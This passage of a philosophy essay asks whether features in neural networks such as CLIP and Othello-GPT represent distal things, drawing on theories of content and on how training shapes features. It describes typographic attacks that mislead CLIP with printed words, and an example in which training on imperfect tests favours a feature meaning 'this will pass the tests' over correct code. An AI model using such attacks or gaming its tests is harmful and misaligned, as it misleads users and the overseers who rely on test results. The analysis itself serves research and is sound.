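|---|---|---|
| Probability of the candidate, given the feature | 0.90 | 1 |
| Probability of the feature, given the candidate | 0.75 | 1 |
| Gain in the candidate's probability from the feature | 0.78 | 0.90 |
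| Mutual information with the feature | 0.29 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Roche and Sober's squared measure | 0.80 | 0.99 |

S scores highest on every measure. In Roche and Sober's chain, the retinal pattern screened off the dog, but the dog could still be the most probable candidate because the brain state sometimes occurred without the pattern. Here no candidate can be more probable than S, because the feature is active only when the input is in S.

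Even the squared measure, which earlier scored the dog above S, can no longer do so. If the feature has probability q, and a dog has probability p given the feature, then the overall probability of a dog is at least pq. The dog's score is therefore at most p² − p²q², which is never more than 1 − q², the score for S. The dog can tie with S only if dogs are present exactly when the feature is active.

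One might object that S often has no description except "the inputs that activate this feature", so saying that the feature is active because the input belongs to S explains nothing. This is a good reason to leave S out of a scientific explanation, and Schulte would add that a long disjunction of inputs is unnatural. But neither point affects the probabilities, so the case for a distal content has to rest on something other than them.

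### Photographs, drawings and written names

An animal passes Dretske's two-route test if it can detect the same thing in more than one way. Some network units seem to pass it too. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit on the image side of CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match images with their captions. The unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and a picture of the written word "spider". By contrast, a face unit in an older image classifier did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

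The Spider-Man unit can be active without any particular visual appearance and without the written word, so by Dretske's reasoning it is about neither. But the sight and sound of a rattlesnake both come from the snake, whereas the word "spider" on a poster need not come from any spider. The photograph and the word both make similar captions likely, so the unit might mean that something to do with Spider-Man is shown or mentioned. Goh and colleagues compare such units to the topic features of language models, and worry that the term "concept neurons" would encourage people to overinterpret them.

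What a unit is about may also depend on the activation threshold. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand to study a unit for Donald Trump. More than 90 per cent of the images that raised its activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, but it also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. The set S therefore contains mostly images related to Trump when the threshold is high, and lowering the threshold adds images of his associates.

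Goh and colleagues found a unit that responds to the letters "-ing" in different font sizes and even when they are rotated, but size constancy also depends on distance cues. To test a network for size constancy, a researcher would need pictures of the same object at several distances and pictures of different-sized objects that fill the same part of the image, and would then look for a feature whose value follows the object's real size. Such a feature would be good evidence of a constancy mechanism, but it would still be active exactly when the input belonged to its own S.

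### Errors from written labels

A unit that responds to both objects and words can cause a system to misclassify an image because of text printed on it. When Goh and colleagues printed the word "pizza" eight times over a picture of a chihuahua, CLIP's probability for *pizza* rose to 83.7 per cent and its probability for *Chihuahua* fell from 17.5 per cent to 1.5. They tested these *typographic attacks* on 1,000 images. Printing "trash" made the classifier choose *waste container* 95.4 per cent of the time, and printing "$$$" made it choose *piggy bank* 36.4 per cent of the time.

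According to OpenAI's summary of the research, the second result relies on a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". If the unit's response means that a piggy bank is there, the response is wrong when someone prints "$$$" over a picture of a dog. If it means that the picture shows or mentions money, the response is correct, and the error comes later, when the classifier treats it as evidence of a piggy bank. The system as a whole misclassifies the dog, but this doesn't show that the unit's response was wrong.

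People make a similar mistake in the Stroop test, where they have to name the ink colour of a word that names a different colour. The mismatch makes them slower and less accurate, but nobody concludes that our perceptions of colour are about words.

The weakness extends beyond the first CLIP models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that tests of 99 vision-language models on the SCAM benchmark found an average accuracy loss of 26 per cent when pictures contained misleading text.

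### Removing one route

Fodor would presumably say that the written word "spider" activates a network's spider feature only because the look of spiders does, just as the question about Fido causes thoughts of dogs only because dogs do. We can test this by disabling the network's response to either written words or photographs and checking whether the other response survives.

| Do photographs still work without the response to words? | Do words still work without the response to photographs? | What Fodor's conditions imply |
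|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the feature is about the thing in the photographs |
| no | yes | it is about the word |
| yes | yes | no content, since neither response depends on the other |
| no | no | no content, since the dependence runs both ways |

There is good evidence about the first column, at least for whole systems. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked CLIP's *attention heads*, which carry information from one part of the input to another, by how much of their attention went to text in an image. Starting at the top, they switched off each head that made the model vulnerable to false labels, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by 1 per cent. They switched off at most 10.1 per cent of the heads, and accuracy on falsely labelled images rose by up to 22.06 percentage points on one test set.

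The loss on ordinary pictures was small partly because of this stopping rule. But the rule applied to only one collection of images, and the loss on others was also mostly within 1 per cent. Liu and colleagues got a similar result in five versions of CLIP. They found that most heads they could classify dealt mainly with either the look of objects or written text. When they turned the text-reading heads' attention away from the image, accuracy on misleading pictures improved by up to 46.9 per cent, and general accuracy fell by no more than 1 per cent.

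To fill in the second column, researchers would have to disable the heads that process objects and see whether written words still activate the feature. If the two kinds of head are as separate as Liu and colleagues suggest, the words probably would. The feature would then belong in the third row, and it would have no content under Fodor's conditions. Researchers would also need to measure the feature itself, because a system can classify pictures correctly without it.

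Suppose words did stop activating the feature, so that it belonged in the first row. This would favour the photographs over the words, but would not show that the feature is about spiders rather than *pictures that look like spiders*. Switching off heads shows how one response inside the network depends on another, but not what would happen if spiders looked different. We already know that the network would respond to old photographs exactly as before, because its weights would be the same. By Fodor's test, the law about S is therefore always the basic one, as the law about the set of stimuli was for D.

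The result can also depend on how we remove the response. Hufe and colleagues set a head's contribution to zero, while Liu and colleagues redirected a head's attention. Switching off the feature itself would stop both photographs and words from activating it. This resembles Cummins's objection that Fodor's answer depends on where we break the causal chain.

Retraining is less precise. We could retrain a network on images with all the text removed, but its other features would change too, and there might no longer be a spider feature to compare. Goh and colleagues report that which people get their own unit is partly a matter of chance, and that Trump was the only person with a unit in every CLIP model they examined. Retraining might also show only that the network first learned to respond to words because it already responded to pictures. Fodor's theory excludes this sort of historical dependence,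 as in the case of the bell and the food.

### A list that comes to an end

Dretske and Fodor both answered the appeal to a long list of stimuli by saying that the list is open-ended. This answer is weaker for a network whose weights no longer change. A text model has a fixed *vocabulary* of tokens and a *context length*, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, so its list of possible inputs is finite. With 50,000 tokens and a context length of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 inputs of the full length. Nobody could write them all down, but for a given feature the network's weights determine which of them belong to S.

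A prompt can teach a network a new sign. If it explains that "zib" will stand for *dog*, a dog feature may start to respond to "zib". Although this resembles the kangaroo rat learning a new smell, the explanation and the word "zib" together form an input that belonged to S before anyone typed it. The list that Dretske expected to keep changing therefore stays the same as long as the weights do.

Further training can change S, so the open-ended list might belong to the training process rather than to the trained network. A realist who gives this reply needs to explain what function training gives a feature.

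### Reading the board from a list of moves

Othello-GPT is a useful test because researchers can calculate the board position from the moves. Othello starts with two black and two white discs in the middle of a 64-square board, and Black goes first. Each player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The enclosed discs then change colour.

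In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the middle. They trained one version on records of championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program made legal moves at random. The synthetic version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent before training. When they removed from the synthetic training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, the rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

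They then trained probes to work out from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used a weighted sum of the activations were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but the best probe of a more complex kind was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the accuracy of weighted-sum probes rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 when they were trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white. So the network has features for the squares, in the sense of directions in its activations.

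To test whether the network uses this information, both groups changed the activations so that the probe reported a different disc on one square, then checked whether the network's predictions fit the altered position. If that position had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

| Experiment | Average errors without the change | Average errors with the change |
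|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, positions that can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, positions that cannot occur | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, a disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, a disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The positions that cannot occur in a game seem to favour the board over the moves as the content. No legal list of moves leads to them, so *the moves so far lead to this position* could never be true. But someone could set up such a position by hand, and the network's predictions fit it. A critic can reply that the network has a separate feature for each square, and that each feature can mean *the moves so far leave a black disc here*. The experiment would then have produced several contents that can't all be true together, although each could be true in some other game.

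There is also evidence that the network does not always rely on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct position. They suggest that simpler clues may be enough once few squares are empty. However, changing the board features still affected the predictions late in the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) says earlier work uncovered a two-step procedure, in which the network first updates the position and then uses it to predict moves. This procedure may be only part of what the network does.

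### Two orders, one position

Different lists of moves can lead to the same position. Each square is named by its row and column, so C5 is in the third row and fifth column. Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. The table shows two games in which Black plays C5 and D6 in opposite orders and White plays C6 in between.

| After move | Game 1: C5, C6, D6 | Game 2: D6, C6, C5 |
|---|---|---|
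| 1 | Black: C5, D4, D5, E5. White: E4 | Black: D4, D5, D6, E5. White: E4 |
| 2 | Black: C5, D4, E5. White: C6, D5, E4 | Black: D4, D6, E5. White: C6, D5, E4 |
| 3 | Black: C5, D4, D5, D6, E5. White: C6, E4 | Black: C5, D4, D5, D6, E5. White: C6, E4 |

The disc on D5 changes colour on every move of both games, and the two games end in the same position. White's only legal moves are then C4 and E6. A network that tracks the position should therefore give the same continuations after either move list, although they are different inputs.

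The square D5, in the middle of the board, has no token, so a feature for its colour can't be about a token for that square. But the feature's value still depends only on the tokens for other squares.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks treat two lists of moves alike when both lead to the same position. They sampled continuations in which the network gave every move a probability above 1 per cent after one list, and checked whether it also did so after the other. The synthetic version of Othello-GPT scored 0.98 out of 1. The championship version scored 0.00, even though it had done well on the earlier tests.

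In another test, Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the network's chosen moves with random legal ones. The synthetic version still completed 97 per cent of its games legally, while the championship version completed only 5 per cent.

These results count against the championship version, but the score of 0.00 needs careful interpretation. The order of the moves may carry information about how the players think, and a network that predicts their choices could use it even if it represented the position perfectly. A position also counted as a failure if just one of 30 sampled continuations failed. The games with replaced moves are stronger evidence, because there the network only had to make legal moves.

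### A board that exists only in the rules

The synthetic version seems to have what the earlier cases lacked. Different inputs lead to the same state, the network uses that state, and we have a simple description of what the inputs have in common. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network's state as an internal representation of the external state of the board. But it is unclear whether the board is a distal cause, or whether any board exists at all.

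A dog causes the pixels in its photograph, but the position after three moves of a championship game does not cause those moves. The players' choices cause both the position and the record of the game, just as a fall in air pressure causes both a storm and a low barometer reading. The position does affect the next move, because the players look at it. But the feature for D5 is about the current position, and the network has read only the moves that led to it.

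On Neander's theory, a state's content must be a cause of the state, so the D5 feature cannot be about the present position. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models can meet the requirements of theories of content, and gives their representations of board states as an example. That may be true of theories like Collier's, which replace causation with covariation, but it is not true of Neander's.

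In the synthetic games, the only "board" was presumably something the program stored to work out which moves were legal. If a researcher types in a list of moves that nobody has played, there may be no board at all. The rules still determine a position, as arithmetic determines the total of a column of figures that nobody has added up, but the position does not cause the moves any more than the total causes the figures. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects the moves to the board through a rule for updating the position and a convention that links each token to a square.

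The network never receives the convention for which token stands for which square, and the moves do not determine it. Suppose we swap rows and columns, so that the token C5 stands for the square E3, D6 for F4, and so on. The starting position stays the same, and every legal game is still legal. Under the new convention, the feature we took to be about D5 is about E4. The synthetic training games fit both conventions equally well, since the program chose them without any strategy. People who record real games do use a convention, but then the link to a particular square comes from them.

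Actual boards also made little difference to what the networks learned. The championship games presumably took place on real boards, but the network trained on them did far worse on Vafa and colleagues' tests than the one trained on games generated by a program. The synthetic set had more than a hundred times as many games, so the comparison is not a fair test of the value of real boards. But it does show that a network can track a position very well without any causal connection to a physical board.

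A realist could accept that the feature is about a position in this abstract sense. The feature could still be wrong, for example by indicating White on D5 after a list of moves that leaves Black there. Its set S would then differ slightly from the set of lists that leave a black disc on D5, and the mismatched lists would be the feature's errors. This would be a kind of misrepresentation without a distal cause. This account would not work for Anna's message about the dog on Mill Road, because no rule determines from her words whether a dog was there.

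## Whether training gives network features distal functions

On theories like Neander's and Shea's, a network feature could have a definite content if training gave it a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these functions usually arise by natural selection "or by some other similar process". *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that a theory that derives functions only from evolutionary history will struggle with language models, because they did not evolve. Applying these theories to networks requires showing that training is similar enough to natural selection, and that it selects features for tracking dogs rather than text about dogs.

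### How training changes a weight

Most training uses *gradient descent*. The network makes a prediction, a number called the *loss* measures how bad the prediction was, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

Suppose a text model has a feature with the value 1 when a text describes a dog and 0 otherwise, and a weight w connects the feature to the word "barked". When the feature is active, the model gives "barked" a probability of p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−w). If the training program uses the standard loss and takes small steps, w changes by

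+0.1 × (1 − p) if "barked" comes next, and −0.1 × p if another word does.

At the start w is 0 and p is 0.5, so the first step moves w up or down by 0.05. If "barked" comes next three times in four (a high figure, to keep the example simple), w rises to about 1.1, which brings p to about 0.75. When the feature is inactive, w does not change.

So w ends up at 1.1 because the feature was active when a certain word tended to follow. The program adjusts the earlier weights, which determine when the feature is active, in the same way. This is much like Dretske's account of recruitment, in which a state gains control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

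### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) argues that training is a form of selection. If we define a network's fitness as the negative of its loss, lowering the loss raises its fitness. The network corresponds to the thing that evolves, the weights correspond to traits, and small improvements add up. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly describes gradient descent as a selective force that strengthens useful patterns of weights within one large network. Even Cojocariu, who denies that text models are connected to the world in the right way, accepts that training involves genuine selection.

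However, a network in training has no offspring and does not compete with other networks. In natural selection, animals with different traits live side by side and some leave more descendants. Gradient descent instead calculates which small change would lower the loss and makes that change, so the worse alternatives never exist. Unlike mutations, these changes are not random.

On Shea's theory, learning can determine what counts as success, which answers the point about offspring. A rat that learns to press a lever for food does not need to reproduce for the learning to count. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the theory to the training of language models for this reason.

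*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* replies to the objection about randomness that counting biased search as selection does little harm. Some evidence also suggests that the difference has little effect on the result. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) compared gradient descent with simulated evolution on the simple task of learning a sine curve. The average weights of the evolved networks were close to those that gradient descent produced, except for some of the largest weights.

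Similar results do not prove that the two processes are of the same kind. But a trait's function depends on why the trait is there, and in both cases a weight has its value because of its effect on the loss. In gradient descent, the network's earlier weights are also rivals of a sort, since they existed and predicted worse.

A more serious difficulty is that gradient descent does not change a weight that has no effect on the loss. In an animal, a useless organ uses energy, and mutations gradually damage it. But unless training also penalises large weights, a network feature may survive to the end of training without ever having improved predictions. Its survival is therefore not evidence that it has a function. To show that it has one, we would need to know that it improved predictions during training and that the weights that produce it changed for that reason.

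Coelho Mollo and Millière also extend the idea of selection to a trained model reading a prompt. If the prompt gives several examples of a task, such as matching the names of colours to computer codes, the model may in effect search for a rule that fits them. They suggest that this search can select patterns of activity for a task that concerns the world, even though the model's weights don't change. This stretches the notion of selection further, because nothing of the selected pattern persists until the next prompt.

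### Two identical networks

If functions depend on training history, two networks with the same weights can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a language model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They accept that its states are not about anything, as many theorists do for Swampman. A short period of training could begin to give those states content.

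In Coelho Mollo and Millière's other example, someone trains a model only to predict text, but by luck it ends up with the same weights as a model also trained on human feedback. They hold that the first model's states have only the contents that predicting text can give them, and so lack any contents that the second model's states got from human feedback.

If a feature's content depends on how the network was trained, experiments on the finished network alone cannot establish that content. Switching off attention heads or changing the activations for one square of the Othello board would give the same results in a trained model and in an identical network that arose by chance. Such experiments can still show what a feature does, and with the training records that may be enough to work out its function.

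### What predicting the next word rewards

Williams argues that next-token prediction makes a model better at producing probable continuations, whether or not they are true. His example is the question "What is the capital of Poland?" Suppose the capital moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people have not heard and go on writing "Warsaw". The answer "Warsaw" is then a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict the next token.

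Now suppose the model is still in training, and 98 per cent of new texts have "Warsaw" and 2 per cent have "Kraków". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 has an average loss of about 0.10. A model that gives "Kraków" 0.98 and "Warsaw" 0.02 has an average loss of about 3.83. Training would therefore push a model that correctly favoured "Kraków" towards "Warsaw".

Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a model gets from a country to its capital by adding a particular vector to its activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it often produced the right capital, such as Beijing for China, though in 37 per cent of cases the vector had no effect. The model clearly uses the vector, but the experiment does not show whether the vector represents the relation between a country and its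 capital or a pattern in how people write about them.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the features of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the model's proximate function is to predict the next token, but if it does this by tracking something in the world, its states may also have an ultimate function that concerns the world. They argue that when texts have an underlying structure, learning that structure is an efficient way to predict them. They say that Othello-GPT's board features developed because they helped to predict legal moves, so their function is to carry information about the board.

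This resembles Neander's argument that when selection favours a system for doing one thing by means of another, it favours the system for both. But in a text model the means and the end are reversed. A toad responds to prey by responding to light, and prey is the end because only prey feeds it. A text model would benefit from keeping track of dogs only because this improved its predictions of words, so keeping track of dogs is the means and predicting words is the end. The version of Neander's distality principle that favours the end therefore picks out the prey rather than the light for the toad, but the text rather than the dog for the model.

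The causal version of her principle gives the opposite result. It selects the most distal cause that the system has the function of responding to, and the dog is a more distal cause than the text. But this result holds only if the model has the function of responding to dogs.

Suppose that 100 training texts describe a dog. In 60 the dog was real, in 10 the writer had mistaken a fox for a dog, and in 30 the writer made the dog up. "Barked" is equally likely to come next in all three groups. A feature that was active only for the 60 real dogs would not help predict "barked" in the other 40 texts, so training would favour a feature that is active for all 100. That feature would track whether a text describes a dog, not whether there was one. In a note, Williams makes the related point that people often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional.

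The content *a text describes a dog* differs from a statistic about words. The same feature could be active for "the spaniel", "Rex" and "my four-legged friend", which share no words. So even if training does not make the feature about dogs, the feature may still be about more than which words occur together.

Sometimes the facts do affect the text. Anna may write the next day that the animal on Mill Road turned out to be a fox. If her first message contains a clue to this, such as a bushy tail, a feature that responded to the clue would help the model predict the correction. Training could then favour features that track what was really there. This probably happens more often where writers check and correct one another, as in scientific papers, than in fiction.

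In Othello, the text almost always matches the facts, which makes it a favourable case for the view that prediction selects for tracking something beyond the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say it is special.

### The model on Mars

Cojocariu thinks there is a more basic problem than invented dogs. A frog's detector is active while a fly is in view and stops when the fly has gone, but a text model's states do not depend in this way on flies or fires being present. He imagines people who settle on Mars and take a language model with them. Their use of words like "heavy" and "outside" soon changes, because gravity is weaker and going outside without protection is fatal. The model keeps suggesting stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

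The example shows that the model does not adapt, but this does not settle what its states are about. Shea would say that a toad surrounded by small moving things that are not food keeps misrepresenting them. Someone could likewise say that the model's states are about conditions on Earth and mislead people on Mars. Cojocariu's argument about what was selected supports his conclusion better. He says that the frog's detector evolved because it helped the frog cope with the world, while training keeps whatever makes a text model's language adequate.

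### Matching pictures with captions

The same reasoning applies to CLIP, the system with a unit for Spider-Man. CLIP was trained to match pictures with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training could give its states the function of tracking things in the world, because only a correct match counts as success.

In the typographic attacks, a unit that responds to printed words as well as objects may be doing just what training selected it for, since a caption for the chihuahua with "pizza" printed over it might well mention pizza.

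Adding a camera or a body to a text model does not change its functions unless further training follows. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks instructions into steps and a robot carries them out. Nobody adjusted the language model according to whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's actions gave the model's states no new functions.

### Reward for an outcome

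Developers often train a text model further with *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever produced a high reward. In the usual method with human feedback, which Williams describes, reviewers compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The reward model then scores each new answer, and the training program uses the score to adjust the text model.

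Williams notes that, unlike next-token prediction, training on human feedback selects answers by standards that depend on their meaning. But, as Cojocariu objected, the facts affect the model through the reviewer's beliefs, and the reward model also has to predict the reviewer's preferences correctly. The judgment reaches the model only as a single number, so two answers with the same score get the same reward even if one is false. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that this training redirects a model's features towards human beliefs.

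Grindrod has a different objection to relying on human feedback. He finds it odd that a relatively minor procedure should determine whether a model's states are about the world, since that procedure is not what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness is irrelevant, because simple animals have states with content and a system without any could produce impressive results. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't solve the problem of useless weights. Human feedback may leave many features unchanged, and we cannot assume that it kept them because they helped produce accurate answers.

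A network's connection with the world is closer when reward depends on an action rather than on producing the right words. In a 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robots whose networks learn from a combination of images, instructions and records of movement. They argue that training keeps some of these networks' states because those states help the robot achieve a result, such as picking up an object.

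But something has to register the result, such as a camera that indicates whether a block is in a box or a test program that indicates whether software works. The table shows what directly determines which states persist in each case.

| Process | What determines which states persist | Can a state benefit when the thing in the world is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution of the toad | whether toads with the state feed and breed | no, because without prey there is no meal |
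| Predicting text | the next token | yes, if a writer invents the dog |
| Human feedback | the reward model's score | yes, if a false answer scores well |
| Reward for an outcome | a report from a sensor or program | yes, if the report is wrong |

The report is a near link in the causal chain, like the retinal pattern. Given what the network did and what reward it received, the weights change in the same way whether or not the block was really in the box. One might conclude that training can only select features for tracking the reward signal.

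That conclusion would also apply to animals that learn. When Mia enjoys a dog licking her hand, an event in her brain causes her to learn, and an electrode could presumably produce the same event without a dog. Yet it seems right to say that she learned to reach for dogs because they licked her. The licks explain the learning because they caused the enjoyment in nearly every case.

Whether an outcome explains a network's training depends on how well the reward signal matched it. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct. The tests accept all 60, but also 5 that contain errors. The model chooses which programs to submit, and receives a reward for each one that passes and a penalty for each one that fails. A feature that tracks correct programs would earn 60 rewards, while one that tracks programs that will pass would earn 65. Over many rounds, training favours a feature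 that means *this will pass the tests*.

If the tests caught every error, the two features would earn the same rewards and training would not favour either. A theorist could then say, as in Mia's case, that the correctness of the programs explains the rewards, since the tests accepted the programs because they were correct. A critic could answer that the weights would have changed in the same way if the tests had accepted the programs for some other reason.

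People write and select the tests to track correct programs. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on an online forum, traces purposes back through a chain in which gradient descent optimised the language model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. This may explain why the *tests* have the function of tracking correctness, and so fail at that function when they accept a faulty program. It does not give a feature inside the model the same function if the feature persisted by exploiting that failure.

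### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids these difficulties by not appealing to training. It argues that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions can come from the intentions of the people who design, deploy or use them. It calls these *deployment functions*. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting text.

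The function of a part depends on what it contributes to the function of the whole. Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers cannot give functions to parts of a network that they do not understand. The paper replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but the paper holds that the minerals had the function of forming them, because this helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

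Deployment functions allow for error, since a part can fail to make its contribution. The paper argues that they also suit the aims of researchers, who mostly want to explain how a model performs in its present use and are less interested in how it came to be that way. On this view, the Swamp LLM's states would acquire content as soon as someone deployed it.

The proposal handles distality well when the task concerns the world. Suppose a council uses a text model to warn residents about loose dogs. A warning succeeds only if there is a dog, so whether the feature has helped depends on the dog rather than on Anna's message. Likewise, the worm rather than the pattern of light explained the toad's meals.

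The proposal also makes content easy to change. If a newspaper uses the same model to sort messages by topic, the feature helps whenever a message is about a dog, real or not, so the feature's content becomes *this message is about a dog*. The proposal also does not explain the contents of the intentions that fix these functions.

### The first examples behind a feature

Prinz's theory does not use functions, but it also depends on history, because it includes a condition on what first caused a concept. To apply this condition to a network, we have to find what first caused a feature.

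A feature may have no first cause. A direction in the space of activation vectors exists before training starts, and even with random weights, every input already has some value along it. Gradient descent then changes the weights in many small steps, usually using a random batch of examples for each. By the time the direction responds mainly to dogs, thousands of texts may have contributed, including some that do not mention dogs.

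*Data attribution* is the attempt to trace a network's behaviour back to particular training examples. In the simplest form of gradient descent, we could in principle record how much each example changed each weight and add up the amounts. But each amount depends on the examples before it. In the "barked" example, the first text in which the word comes next raises w from 0 to 0.05, and an identical second text raises it by only about 0.049. If we removed the first text, the second would raise w by 0.05. So the record shows how much a text changed the weight, but not how different the weight would have been without that text.

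A researcher could also leave a text out and retrain the network. But in a large network one text rarely matters alone, and the new network may have no feature that clearly matches the old one. Retraining can show that a group of texts was important without showing which came first, so Prinz's condition would have to refer to a group of early causes rather than a single one. That would also reduce the damage from one misleading example, such as the fox that Mia's father called a dog.

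Even a perfect attribution method would trace a feature only to training documents, because the calculation begins with the tokens the network received. It might show that Anna's message helped to form the feature, but not whether she saw a dog. To find that out, we would have to investigate Anna. For a network trained on synthetic Othello games, the method would lead only to lists of moves that a program had generated, and for an image classifier, only to photographs.

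Prinz's other condition, covariation, also favours the document. A text about a dog usually activates the feature, whereas a dog does so only if someone writes about it and the model reads the text. On his theory, the feature therefore seems to refer to texts about dogs, much as Mia's concept referred to pictures if she learned it from a picture book.

Prinz's exception for people who defer to their community might let the dogs that writers have seen count toward what a text model's states are about. But a person who defers presumably intends to use a word as others do, and a model could have such an intention only if some of its states already had content.
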